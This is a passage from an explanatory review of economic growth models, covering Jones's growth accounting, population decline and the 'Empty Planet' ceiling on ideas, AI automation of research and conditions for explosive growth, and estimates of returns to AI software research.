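Jones regards the results for individual products as evidence against the product-variety models. Aghion and his co-authors replied that entrepreneurs abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve.

Some evidence on fields of technology is consistent with this. The 1990s burst of breakthrough patents faded as computing matured, but breakthroughs were rising again by the end of the data, perhaps because firms were combining computing with other products. According to Fort and colleagues, a 2025 study by the economist Teng found a similar pattern in pharmaceuticals, where chemists discover fewer new molecular building blocks but make up for it by combining existing ones.

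The chip industry was an exception to the pattern. When progress became harder, companies raised their research effort 18-fold instead of moving on. Corn breeders also spent far more. Chips and corn may be unusual because customers have no good substitute for them, so better versions stay valuable even as research costs rise. Bloom and his co-authors needed decades of data on each product, so they could study only products that companies had kept improving. To test Aghion's account, economists would need records that follow research on new products from the start, including products that companies later dropped.

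## 2021 and 2022: what rising research effort added to past growth, and a future with fewer researchers

In Jones's model, long-run growth is only about 0.3 per cent a year. He attributes the rest of America's 2 per cent annual growth to changes that cannot continue for ever, and in his 2021 paper on the past and future of growth he estimated how much each change contributed.

### Where the 2 per cent came from

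His accounting treats income per person as a product:

income per person = h × ℓ × M × A, with A = (s × L)^r

Here h is the skill that workers gain from schooling, ℓ is the share of the population with jobs, and M measures how well the economy matches people and capital to jobs, with 1 as a perfect match. The stock of ideas depends on the number of researchers, which is the share of workers in research, s, times the number of workers, L. Jones leaves out capital because the amount of capital per dollar of output has hardly changed since the 1950s. The growth rates of things multiplied together add up, so income per person grows at the rate

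growth of h + growth of ℓ + growth of M + r × (growth of s + growth of L)

| Source | What changed | Percentage points of growth a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Nearly one more year per person each decade, worth 5 to 7% of output per worker | 0.5 | The length of a life |
| Employment | Share of people with jobs rose from 55% to 62% | 0.2 | Everyone has a job |
| Allocation of talent | Women and Black Americans faced less discrimination | 0.3 | No talent left in the wrong job |
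| Research share | Rose by about 2% a year | 0.7 | Everyone does research |
| Population | Grew by about 1% a year | 0.3 | None in the model |

Only population growth can contribute for ever, and it accounts for less than a fifth of the total.

The figure for talent comes from a 2019 study by Chang-Tai Hsieh, Jones and two colleagues, covering 1960 to 2010. Jones calls the figure very uncertain because other economists found that American manufacturing had become worse at allocating workers and capital. However, at least two thirds of that decline may be measurement error.

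Jones's split between research share and population rests on an assumed value of r. Subtracting the other sources of growth leaves 1 percentage point for ideas, which cannot determine both r and the growth of the research share, so he set r at one third and worked out the rest. If r were a quarter, population would have contributed 0.25 points and the research share would have risen by 3 per cent a year. Two studies of migration, one of Europeans moving to the United States between 1880 and 1920 and one of Germans resettled after the Second World War, suggest an r of about 0.7 to 1.3. At 0.9, population would explain nearly all the growth from ideas, and the long-run rate would be 0.9 per cent instead of 0.3. But the research share would then have risen by only 0.1 per cent a year, which is hard to reconcile with the counts of researchers. Jones suspects that the migration studies partly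 measure activity that moved from one region to another.

### Steady growth from temporary sources

A source of growth that has a limit can rise steadily for a long time before it gets near that limit. If 1 per cent of workers do research, that share can double three times and still leave 92 per cent of workers doing something else. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 at the end of the century, then stopped rising among young people. Since the 1990s, about 85 per cent of them have finished high school and about a third a four-year college. The average worker's schooling still keeps rising for decades afterwards, as older people with less education retire.

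Jones's accounting explains the average growth rate of 2 per cent better than it explains why growth was steady. The model doesn't require the contributions from changes in schooling, discrimination and research hiring to add up to the same total in every decade. The total stayed roughly constant because several slow trends overlapped, and those trends could end at different times.

If they all ended today, the half of growth that came from schooling, jobs and talent would stop at once, and the growth of ideas would fall slowly towards its long-run rate. With λ = 1, β = 3 and research growing only as fast as the population, at 1 per cent a year, ideas would grow as follows.

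| Years from now | Growth of ideas and income per person (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.44 |
| Eventually | 0.33 |

At the final rate, income takes about 210 years to double.

Growth in research employment has slowed. In the United States, it fell from 3.4 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 per cent a year between 2003 and 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. In the model, if these lower rates lasted, long-run growth would fall by the same proportion, about a third. The slowdown nearly disappears when Jones adds China and Russia, because China hired so many researchers.

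The OECD (2026) reports that researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024. Allowing for rounding, the share grew by 2 to 5 per cent a year, at least as fast as Jones assumed for the past. But that average counts small countries as much as large ones. Research spending, which gives large countries more weight, grew by 2.6 per cent after inflation in 2024, including 3.4 per cent in the United States and 0.4 per cent in the European Union (OECD, 2026). Researchers' pay usually rises faster than prices, so research effort probably grew more slowly than spending.

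### A ceiling on ideas

The long-run rate of 0.3 per cent assumes that the population keeps growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asked what happens if it shrinks instead, as birth rates in rich countries imply. He found that the stock of ideas approaches a limit, and income per person levels off while the population dwindles towards zero. He called this the "Empty Planet".

Suppose research effort falls by 1 per cent a year for ever. The total research that anybody will ever do from now on is then finite. It equals 100 years of work by today's researchers, just as a bank balance of which you spend 1 per cent a year can never pay out more than the balance. When λ is 1, the idea production function makes A^β rise in proportion to the total research done. A finite amount of research therefore produces a finite amount of technology. If research effort falls at the rate x and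 ideas are growing at the rate g₀ today, technology approaches

A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ / (λ × x))^(1/β)

where A₀ is today's level. With β = 3, λ = 1 and both rates at 1 per cent, the bracket is 4 and its cube root is about 1.6. Technology, and income per person with it, never gets more than 60 per cent above today's level. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, which fit the same evidence, the limit is about 90 per cent above.

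The ceiling remains even if β is 0, as Romer assumed. The growth rate then falls as the number of researchers falls, and the ceiling is A₀ × e^(g₀/(λx)).

| Yearly fall in research effort | Ceiling if β = 3 | Years until half the rise is complete (β = 3) | Ceiling if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 times today | 86 | 7.4 times today |
| 1% | 1.6 times | 49 | 2.7 times |
| 2% | 1.4 times | 28 | 1.6 times |

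Jones reports halfway times of 85 to 133 years in the semi-endogenous case, which match a decline of half a per cent a year.

If the population were small but stable, so that research effort stayed constant, technology would rise by the same 60 per cent in the first century and then keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly. Jones's model also assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall as the population shrank.

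The product-variety models are an exception that Jones's paper does not cover. If the number of products fell in step with the population, each product would keep the same number of researchers and go on improving. In the earlier example, where products improve by 1.5 per cent a year and v is one third, income per person would still grow by about 1.2 per cent a year if the population shrank by 1 per cent a year. That growth depends on firms dropping products at the same rate as the population shrinks, and it would end when too few products were left to drop any more.

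### How soon the population might fall

The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projected that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall. According to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024), the same projections show China's population falling from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100.

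Some demographic economists now expect the peak much sooner. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that forecasts a peak of about 9 billion people around 2056. They estimate that the world needs 2.2 births per woman to keep its population stable, slightly more than the 2.1 needed in rich countries, because more people in poor countries die young. They think global fertility has probably already fallen below that level. In 37 countries with recent data, parents had 9.3 per cent fewer children than the United Nations had projected.

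There is little sign that birth rates will recover. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lives has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Changes in the timing of births do not distort this measure. Two thirds of people live in countries where two adults have fewer than two children on average.

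Rich countries had about 1.7 births per woman in the late 2010s. At that rate each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before, so without immigration the population eventually shrinks by roughly 0.7 per cent a year, which is within the range of the table. If the population falls in the countries that do most research, the number of researchers may not fall straight away, because the share of people doing research can still rise. Everyone who will be a researcher over 25 in 2050 is already alive, so lower birth rates now mostly affect research in the second half of the century.

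### Whether fewer births have slowed growth so far

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, found that countries and regions with falling birth rates have had faster growth in output per worker since 1950, the opposite of what a simple reading of Jones's model would suggest. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26 per cent higher GDP per worker in 2020. TFP also grew faster there, and inventors took out more patents for labour-saving technology. Total GDP was not significantly related to birth rates. Acemoglu and his co-authors think that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to develop and adopt machines that replace them.

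These comparisons don't test the ceiling, because ideas cross borders and the world's research effort was rising the whole time. If the number of researchers fell everywhere, no country could make up the loss by borrowing ideas from abroad. In the long run, though, a falling population need not reduce research effort if shortages of researchers lead firms to automate research, as shortages of factory workers led them to automate factories.

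### Waiting too long to have more children

Jones's 2022 paper also lets families choose how many children to have. Parents consider their own happiness and that of their descendants, but not the ideas their children will contribute to everyone else. They therefore have fewer children than would be best for each family line as a whole. In his main example, the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year when families decide for themselves. In the best plan, it grows by 1.16 per cent a year and income per person rises by 0.43 per cent a year.

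The plan stops being the best one if society adopts it too late. As the population shrinks, the stock of ideas per person becomes so large that an extra child's discoveries would add almost nothing to it. Once TFP growth has fallen below about 0.1 per cent a year, even a planner who counts the value of children's ideas would eventually let the population shrink, and the economy would end up on the Empty Planet. With Jones's numbers, TFP growth would take about 240 years to fall from 1 per cent a year to that threshold, and less than a third of the present population would then be left.

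The plan is also extreme, with people spending 46 per cent of their time raising children, compared with 12.5 per cent when they choose for themselves. Real policies have achieved far less. Geruso and Spears point out that payments and other support for parents can change the number of births in a given year without much changing how many children women have in their lifetimes. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in ten years despite generous support. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds that a return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades, because children cost their parents and governments money for two decades before they produce anything.

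### Researchers the world has not used

Fewer than 10 million people, or one or two in every thousand, work full-time in research. Jones therefore sees plenty of room to increase research effort even if the population shrinks. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, while China and India have more than a billion each. As poorer countries develop, the number of researchers could rise threefold or sevenfold. With r at one third, technology would eventually be 1.44 or 1.91 times as high as otherwise. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

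China has already used part of its potential research workforce. Chinese companies employed 126,000 researchers in 1991 and 1.54 million in 2022, a rise of about 8 per cent a year, according to CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. China spent $1.03 trillion on research in 2024, overtaking the United States, which spent $1.01 trillion, according to Hourihan's *It's Official*. Economists do not know how much of this work adds to the world's ideas and how much copies existing technology. If China's population falls as projected, the share of its people doing research will have to more than double by 2100 to keep the number of researchers the same. India has used much less of its potential research workforce. Scientists, engineers and computing professionals make up less than 2 per cent of its workers, compared with about 7 per cent across the OECD.

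Rich countries also miss many potential inventors at home. Women were less than 3 per cent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 per cent in 2016. If women became inventors as often as men do now, without displacing any men, the number of inventors would rise by about three quarters. With r at one third, technology would end up about 21 per cent higher, which would add 0.2 points a year to growth if the gain took a century. Jean-Felix Brouillette, whose patent data Jones uses, estimated in 2021 that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 points a year. Alexander Bell and colleagues found in 2019 that children are more likely to become inventors if they grow up around inventors. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of this exposure, even when they do equally well in school mathematics tests.

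Governments could also pay for more research. Jones cites a 2013 study that used changes in American tax credits to estimate that a dollar of research yields benefits to society worth about 50 cents a year. A return that high suggests that countries do far too little research. But among the nine countries that had reported their 2025 research budgets to the OECD (2026) by March, these budgets fell by more than 5 per cent after inflation, and by 7.9 per cent in the United States. Companies carry out 73 per cent of research in the OECD, so total spending need not fall as much.

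All of these reserves can raise research effort for a long time, but each is limited. If research effort grows by 3 per cent a year, the pace that keeps ideas growing by 1 per cent, the world would use up a threefold increase in researchers in 37 years and a sevenfold increase in 66.

### What machines would have to add

Automation could keep research growing even as the number of human researchers falls. Suppose that number falls by 0.5 per cent a year from now on, and that a machine researcher does the same work as a person. For total research to keep growing by 3 per cent a year, machines would have to do 3.6 times as much research after 50 years as people do today, which would be 82 per cent of the total. After a century they would have to do almost 19 times as much, or 97 per cent of the total.

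With a fixed number of machine researchers, research would no longer dwindle to nothing, so ideas could accumulate without limit. But growth would still fade, as it does with a constant number of people. Steady growth would require the number of machine researchers, or the work each one does, to keep rising.

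## 2017 to 2023: letting machines do the research

Unlike people, machines can be built from an economy's output. If machines do research, higher output means more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output again. A similar loop ran through population until birth rates fell. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, circulated in 2017 and published in 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out the conditions under which machines would restart the loop. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with spinning machines and steam engines.

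### Research as a list of tasks

In their model, research consists of many tasks, such as finding papers, ordering supplies, sequencing genomes and solving equations. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. The idea comes from a 1998 model of goods production by the economist Joseph Zeira. In the simplest version, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly 1. Research effort is then proportional to

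R = K^f × S^(1−f)

where K is the stock of machines and S the number of human researchers. Doubling the machines raises research effort by 7 per cent if f is 0.1, by 41 per cent if f is 0.5 and by 87 per cent if f is 0.9.

Zeira's model of goods production conflicts with history. In the model, automation raises capital's exponent α, and output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. If A grows by 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent when α is one third and by 2 per cent when it is one half. After 150 years of automation, growth and capital's share of income should both have risen substantially, but in the United States both stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century.

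Aghion and colleagues therefore prefer a σ below 1, so that the tasks still left to people limit total output. With σ below 1, a single round of automation in research raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. With σ at 1, it permanently raises growth. With σ above 1, people are not needed for research at all, and accumulating machines makes growth explode under fairly general conditions, even with no further automation. Aghion and colleagues set this case aside partly for that reason. Trammell and Korinek object that economists have neglected explosive cases because they habitually study only models with steady growth, not because every plausible model rules explosions out.

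### Steady automation without more people

Suppose that machines take over a fixed share q of the remaining human tasks every year. The share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and a constant number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. As long as machines are plentiful, research effort behaves as if the number of researchers were growing at the rate

q / (1 − σ)

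With σ at 0.5, halving the number of human tasks quadruples effective research, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and only half as many tasks limit total research output. If q is 1.5 per cent a year, effective research grows by 3 per cent a year with no new researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 3, ideas then grow by 1 per cent a year. Machines would do half of the tasks that people did at the start after 46 years, and 78 per cent after a century.

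The condition that machines are plentiful is hard to meet. In the model, people make the goods, so output and the stock of machines grow only as fast as ideas. The stock of machines would therefore grow by 1 per cent a year while the effective human workforce grew by 3 per cent, and research would eventually be short of machines instead of people. Aghion and colleagues note in passing that their result needs machines to outgrow effective labour. They give a β below 1 (with λ at 1) as a sufficient case, which is far from the American estimate.

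In Trammell and Korinek's more general version, when β is greater than λ and population is constant, ideas can keep growing only if machines also get better at research. In the example, machines would have to improve by 2 per cent a year, so that their number and quality together grow by 3 per cent a year. Computers have improved much faster than that. The result still depends on the assumption that automation proceeds at a constant rate, and neither paper offers a mechanism for this.

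### What full automation does

Once machines can do every task in some part of the economy, growth may accelerate without limit. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. They think Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, was predicting a Type II explosion, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at about 2045, seems to have meant Type I.

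If machines make all goods, including more machines, output is Y = A × K. When the economy saves a share s of its output and machines do not wear out, capital grows at the rate s × A. Any continuing rise in A therefore raises the growth rate, which is a Type I explosion, though it could be a slow one. If capital is growing by 10 per cent a year when automation is complete, and a constant number of human researchers is raising A by 1 per cent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, then A rises by about 60 per cent over the next century. Capital's growth rate reaches only 16 per cent.

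If machines do all the research but people make all the goods, the machine stock grows in step with A. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to A, and growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, β is below 1 and λ is 1, and income becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is about a third, as in the United States, growth fades. Even with machines doing all the research, the extra ideas would not lead to enough new machines to offset the growing difficulty of finding more ideas.

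Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because people have to learn more before they reach the frontier, and an AI might not have that problem. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, an AI has to search among the same harder ones that remain. In their fishing metaphor, AI may help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

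### How much automation makes growth explode

Machines could also do part of the work in both goods production and research. Let α be capital's share of production today and γ (gamma) its share of research, which covers things like computers and laboratory equipment. If machines then take over a share f of what people do now, in both sectors, capital's exponents rise to

a = α + f(1−α) in production

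c = γ + f(1−γ) in research

Assume λ = 1, σ = 1 and a constant number of people, and suppose capital grows at some rate k. Research effort grows at c × k, so the growth of ideas settles at c × k/β, by the formula for long-run growth in Jones's model. Output grows because of better ideas and because of more capital:

growth of output = (c/β + a) × k

New capital comes from saved output. If the bracket is above 1, output grows faster than capital, more output goes into new capital, and capital speeds up, which speeds up output again. If the bracket is below 1, each round is weaker than the last and growth fades. Growth therefore explodes when c/β is greater than 1 − a. Since 1 − a equals (1−α)(1−f), the condition is

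β(1−α)(1−f) < γ + f(1−γ)

The left side is the drag from ideas getting harder to find, multiplied by the share of production that still depends on people. The right side is the share of research that machines do, multiplied by λ when λ is not 1.

With β = 3.1, 1−α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, the left side is 1.86 and the right side is 0.1 when f is 0, so the present economy is far from the threshold. Automation lowers the left side and raises the right side, and the two are equal when f is about 64 per cent.

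However, the value of 3.1 is for labour-augmenting technology, whereas A in this production function also makes capital more productive. Dividing β by 0.6 converts the units and gives 5.2. The left side then starts at 3.1 and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The conversion seems right, because without it, output per person in the model grows by 0.6 per cent a year in the long run when the population grows by 1 per cent, about double the rate in Jones's formula.

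Below the threshold, the same equations give the long-run growth rate. If the population and the number of researchers both grow at rate n, output per person grows at n divided by the gap between the two sides. The table assumes n is 1 per cent.

| Share of human tasks automated (f) | Left side, β = 3.1 | Right side | Long-run growth per person, β = 3.1 | Long-run growth per person, β = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
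| 0% | 1.86 | 0.10 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 1.40 | 0.33 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.55 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.73 | explosive | 5.0% |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.82 | explosive | explosive |

Long-run growth changes little over the first half of the automation, then by a very large amount over a short stretch near the threshold. In the last column, automating a quarter of human work adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. An economist watching growth statistics would therefore have little warning of the larger change.

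Research and production need not be automated together. When ideas are as hard to find as a β of 5.2 implies, automating all research would not be enough to make growth explode. Machines would also have to do 68 per cent of the work that people now do in production. If machines took over no more of research than they do today, they would have to take over 97 per cent of production.

After an economy crossed the threshold, its growth would accelerate over years, not overnight. With full automation, the growth rate eventually doubles each time capital has doubled 1 + β times, which is 4.1 times if β is 3.1 and 6.2 times if it is 5.2. If capital was growing by 30 per cent a year, that rate would take about 7 years to reach 60 per cent in the first case and 10 in the second. Most of the increase over today's growth rate would come from replacing workers with machines that an economy can multiply,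 and only later from better ideas.

Aghion and colleagues had stated a similar condition in their chapter, but the last step of their proof was wrong. Trammell noticed the mistake, and Jones has marked it in the copy on his website, with a link to a different proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Trammell and Korinek's corrected proof looks at whether the growth rates of capital and ideas are rising. Above the threshold, the two rates cannot move in opposite directions for ever, because both would then have to approach constant values, and constant growth is possible only exactly at the threshold. They also cannot both fall, so both rise. The growth rate of A then rises at least as fast as some positive power of A, which makes the explosion Type II.

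These results depend on σ being 1. Aghion and colleagues find that if σ is below 1, only full automation produces an explosion, so the 64 or 75 per cent is a lower bound on the automation required.

### Growth above 30 per cent a year

In his 2021 report, Davidson asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100, roughly ten times its present pace and enough to double output about every two and a half years. His main reason for thinking it might was that AI able to replace workers would restart the old feedback loop between output and ideas. He argued that people who distrust models of that loop should not be confident of steady growth either, because growth has risen a great deal over history for reasons they do not claim to understand, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

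Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time to cause explosive growth this century at more than 30 per cent, and the chance that it would then do so at more than a third. Together these give a chance of explosive growth this century of more than 10 per cent. Without such AI, he thought growth would most likely slow.

The experts in the most thorough survey he found were far more confident of ordinary growth. On average they expected output per person to grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and all of them saw at least a 90 per cent chance that the average would be below 5 per cent. But they were shown growth rates only for the twentieth century and were asked nothing about AI or extreme outcomes. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

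Critics often point out that no large economy has ever grown at close to 30 per cent a year. China averaged 9.5 per cent between 1979 and 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replied that the same reasoning would have failed before, because growth rates of 0.3 per cent a year around 1400 and 3 per cent around 1900 were each far above anything earlier. Another common objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, but the models already include this effect, as β. Davidson took physical and social bottlenecks more seriously, such as regulation, experiments that take time and the speed at which people adjust. He gave them less than an even chance of preventing 30 per cent growth, but said he had spent little time on the question.

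Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, had looked for early signs of an acceleration in the statistics. The key question in his model of production is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates although innovation never speeds up.

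Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. It predicts, for example, that productivity growth will rise as the acceleration approaches and that capital's share of income will move towards 100 per cent. Productivity growth was in fact falling. By the blog post's count, four of the six predictions failed. According to another summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that an acceleration was unlikely before 2100.

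The tests are good evidence that the computers of the time had not started the process in his model, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. If automating research and production moves an economy towards a threshold, growth can look normal until most of the work is automated. Davidson accepted that the statistics made explosive growth unlikely within about twenty years of 2021, but thought they provided little evidence about later decades.

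Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. One argument for it is the loop between output and ideas. They calculate that if machines can do all the research, growth is hyperbolic whenever capital's exponent in production is above 0.68 (1 minus an r of 0.32). But A multiplies every input in their formula, so an r of about 0.19 fits it better and raises the required exponent to about 0.8. Growth can then still be hyperbolic when production depends on land or another fixed input, provided that input's share is below about a fifth.

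The argument that AI workers could multiply quickly does not need any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that a digital worker costs a fixed amount to build, that it does the work of an average American and that technology stands still. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

cost per worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, from the price of computing in 2023 and a guess that the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. At that price it is enough to invest 20 per cent of output, which is normal for a rich country. At $50,000 it would take 46 per cent, and at $150,000 the whole of output. So the conclusion rests heavily on how cheaply a machine can match a worker, including the work that is not computation. Delays of a few years in putting the investment to use lower the growth rate only slightly.

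The remaining argument is that automating many tasks in a short time would raise the level of output so much that growth would be explosive, even if only temporarily.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if countries coordinated for a long time while the cost of training AI kept falling. They find many other objections too vague to assess, because the critics do not work out how much growth a shortage of energy or land would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that figure. Their estimate is several times Davidson's lower bound, although both rely on much the same equations. The models give growth rates for a given amount of automation, but forecasters still have to guess how much automation there will be and whether anything outside the models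 will stop it.

### Distant and nearby ideas

So far, automation has only added to the quantity of research, but it may also change which ideas researchers look for. Martin Weitzman proposed in 1998 that new ideas are combinations of old ones, much like the new plants a gardener gets by crossing two others. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, from 1,024 sets with ten ideas to more than a million with twenty.

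Trammell and Korinek describe a version of this model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl. If a researcher's yield rises only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, the result is Jones's equation again. If it rises with any positive power of that number, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. The three economists suggest that AI could raise the power above zero because it is good at sorting through huge numbers of candidates, as in the search for new drugs. But the model assumes that β is below 1, which does not fit the estimates for the whole economy.

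The opposite worry is that AI could make research less ambitious. Aghion and colleagues had already described an incentive problem in an appendix, where they assume that each innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs people. If machines make the first step almost instantaneous, new products replace old ones so quickly that nobody earns enough from an innovation to pay for its human step, so research stops and growth fades.

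Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, apply the same pressure to the choice of project. In their model, firms choose how distant the ideas they combine are. A distant combination succeeds less often but adds more to knowledge, earns a bigger profit and opens up more possibilities for later research. As in Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, the firm's monopoly lasts only until the next innovation.

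AI helps firms combine any ideas, especially distant ones. In the numerical example, the penalty for distance falls by two thirds as the automated share of research tasks rises from 0 to 100 per cent. At first firms respond by combining more distant ideas. But AI also helps their rivals and attracts more firms into research, so monopolies get shorter. Distant combinations open up more possibilities for rivals, so the monopolies on them shorten most. Beyond some level of automation, firms go back to combining ideas that are close together.

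This reversal does not necessarily slow progress. In the main example, distance peaks when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, but automating more tasks still makes knowledge grow faster because innovations become more frequent. In another example, distant innovations add more to knowledge but also help rivals more, and extra firms interfere less with one another. Distance then peaks at 25 per cent automation and knowledge growth at about 70 per cent, beyond which further automation slows it.

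Bazzichi and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them, so the 70 per cent is not a forecast. They also assume that the price of AI rises in step with wages as knowledge grows. This keeps growth constant at each level of automation and excludes the loop in which better technology makes machines more plentiful. The model therefore cannot be used to tell whether automation would make growth explode. It does include a reason why each automated task might contribute less than the last. This decline comes from how firms earn profits, so policy could reduce it. In the simulations, longer protection for innovators encourages more distant combinations.

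Early evidence on how AI changes scientists' choices is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qianyue Hao and co-authors of papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that research broadened in a single field. After AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structure was previously unknown, relative to those already mapped.

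In two 2025 models by Joshua Gans, AI fills in the gaps between known points. Weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists stay there, and growth rises if ideas are getting harder to find. Only highly capable AI encourages them to explore, which can slow growth by spreading knowledge too thinly for AI to fill the gaps. Gans and Bazzichi's team disagree about whether more powerful AI leads scientists towards distant ideas or away from them, but both conclude that more AI can slow growth.

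## 2024 to 2026: can research on AI software speed itself up?

When machines do the research for a whole economy, the economy has to use its extra output to build more machines before it can do more research, which takes factories and time. AI software has a shorter feedback loop. Better software gets more work out of the chips a company already owns, so if AI systems did the research on their own software, every improvement would enlarge the research workforce without new chips. Researchers call the runaway case a software intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines.

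### Jones's equation with AI as the researchers

Let C be the computing power on which a company runs its AI researchers. Let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research work the AI does per unit of computing power. If people do none of the research, then

R = C × A

and the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = constant × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = constant × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

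If C is fixed, research effort rises in proportion to A, as it does when machines do all the research in Aghion and colleagues' model. Growth therefore speeds up when r is above 1 (λ greater than β), stays constant when r is exactly 1 and fades when r is below 1.

The American economy's r of about a third is far too low for research to speed itself up, but a single technology can have a much higher r, as computer chips do. The choice of units is also less of a problem for software than for chips, because A doubles when the same chips do twice as much research.

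The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of A takes a year. The values of r other than 1 come from published estimates for chess programs, image recognition and language models.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | Time until A is about 1,000 times higher | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 2.2 years | 15 years | never |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.26 | 5.5 months | 7 years | 12 years |
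| 1.89 | 2 months | 4.8 years | 5.6 years |

With the economy's r of 0.32, the tenth doubling would take about 2,800 years. An r slightly below 1 still allows a thousandfold improvement in 15 years. The speed also depends on λ. If λ were 0.3, A in the last row would become infinite after nearly 11 years.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because A measures how much work the AI does, not how intelligent it is. A company could also use its AI researchers to make the AI smarter, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

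### Estimates of r for software

On a balanced growth path, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Several researchers have used this or a similar method to estimate r in fields where they could measure both growth rates. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.26 for computer vision (software that recognises images) and 1.89 for language models, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 from computer vision. Tadepalli collected these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and added one of his own.

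| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The range for language models lies entirely above 1, while all the other ranges include 1. All the central values are far above the economy's r.

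Chess has the best-defined goal, but the measured progress of chess programs depends on the scale. Ord notes that their Elo ratings, the game's standard measure of skill, have risen at a roughly steady rate, which makes progress look linear. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds themselves have grown exponentially. To get a useful r from chess, researchers have to convert ratings into computing power saved.

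Tadepalli's own figure depends heavily on the data. He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. Both rates are in logarithmic units, and they mean that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold and staff about 2.4-fold each year. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measures that differ widely. The last column gives the result for each measure alone, with the same staff growth.

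| Measure of efficiency | Yearly improvement | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train an image recogniser to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
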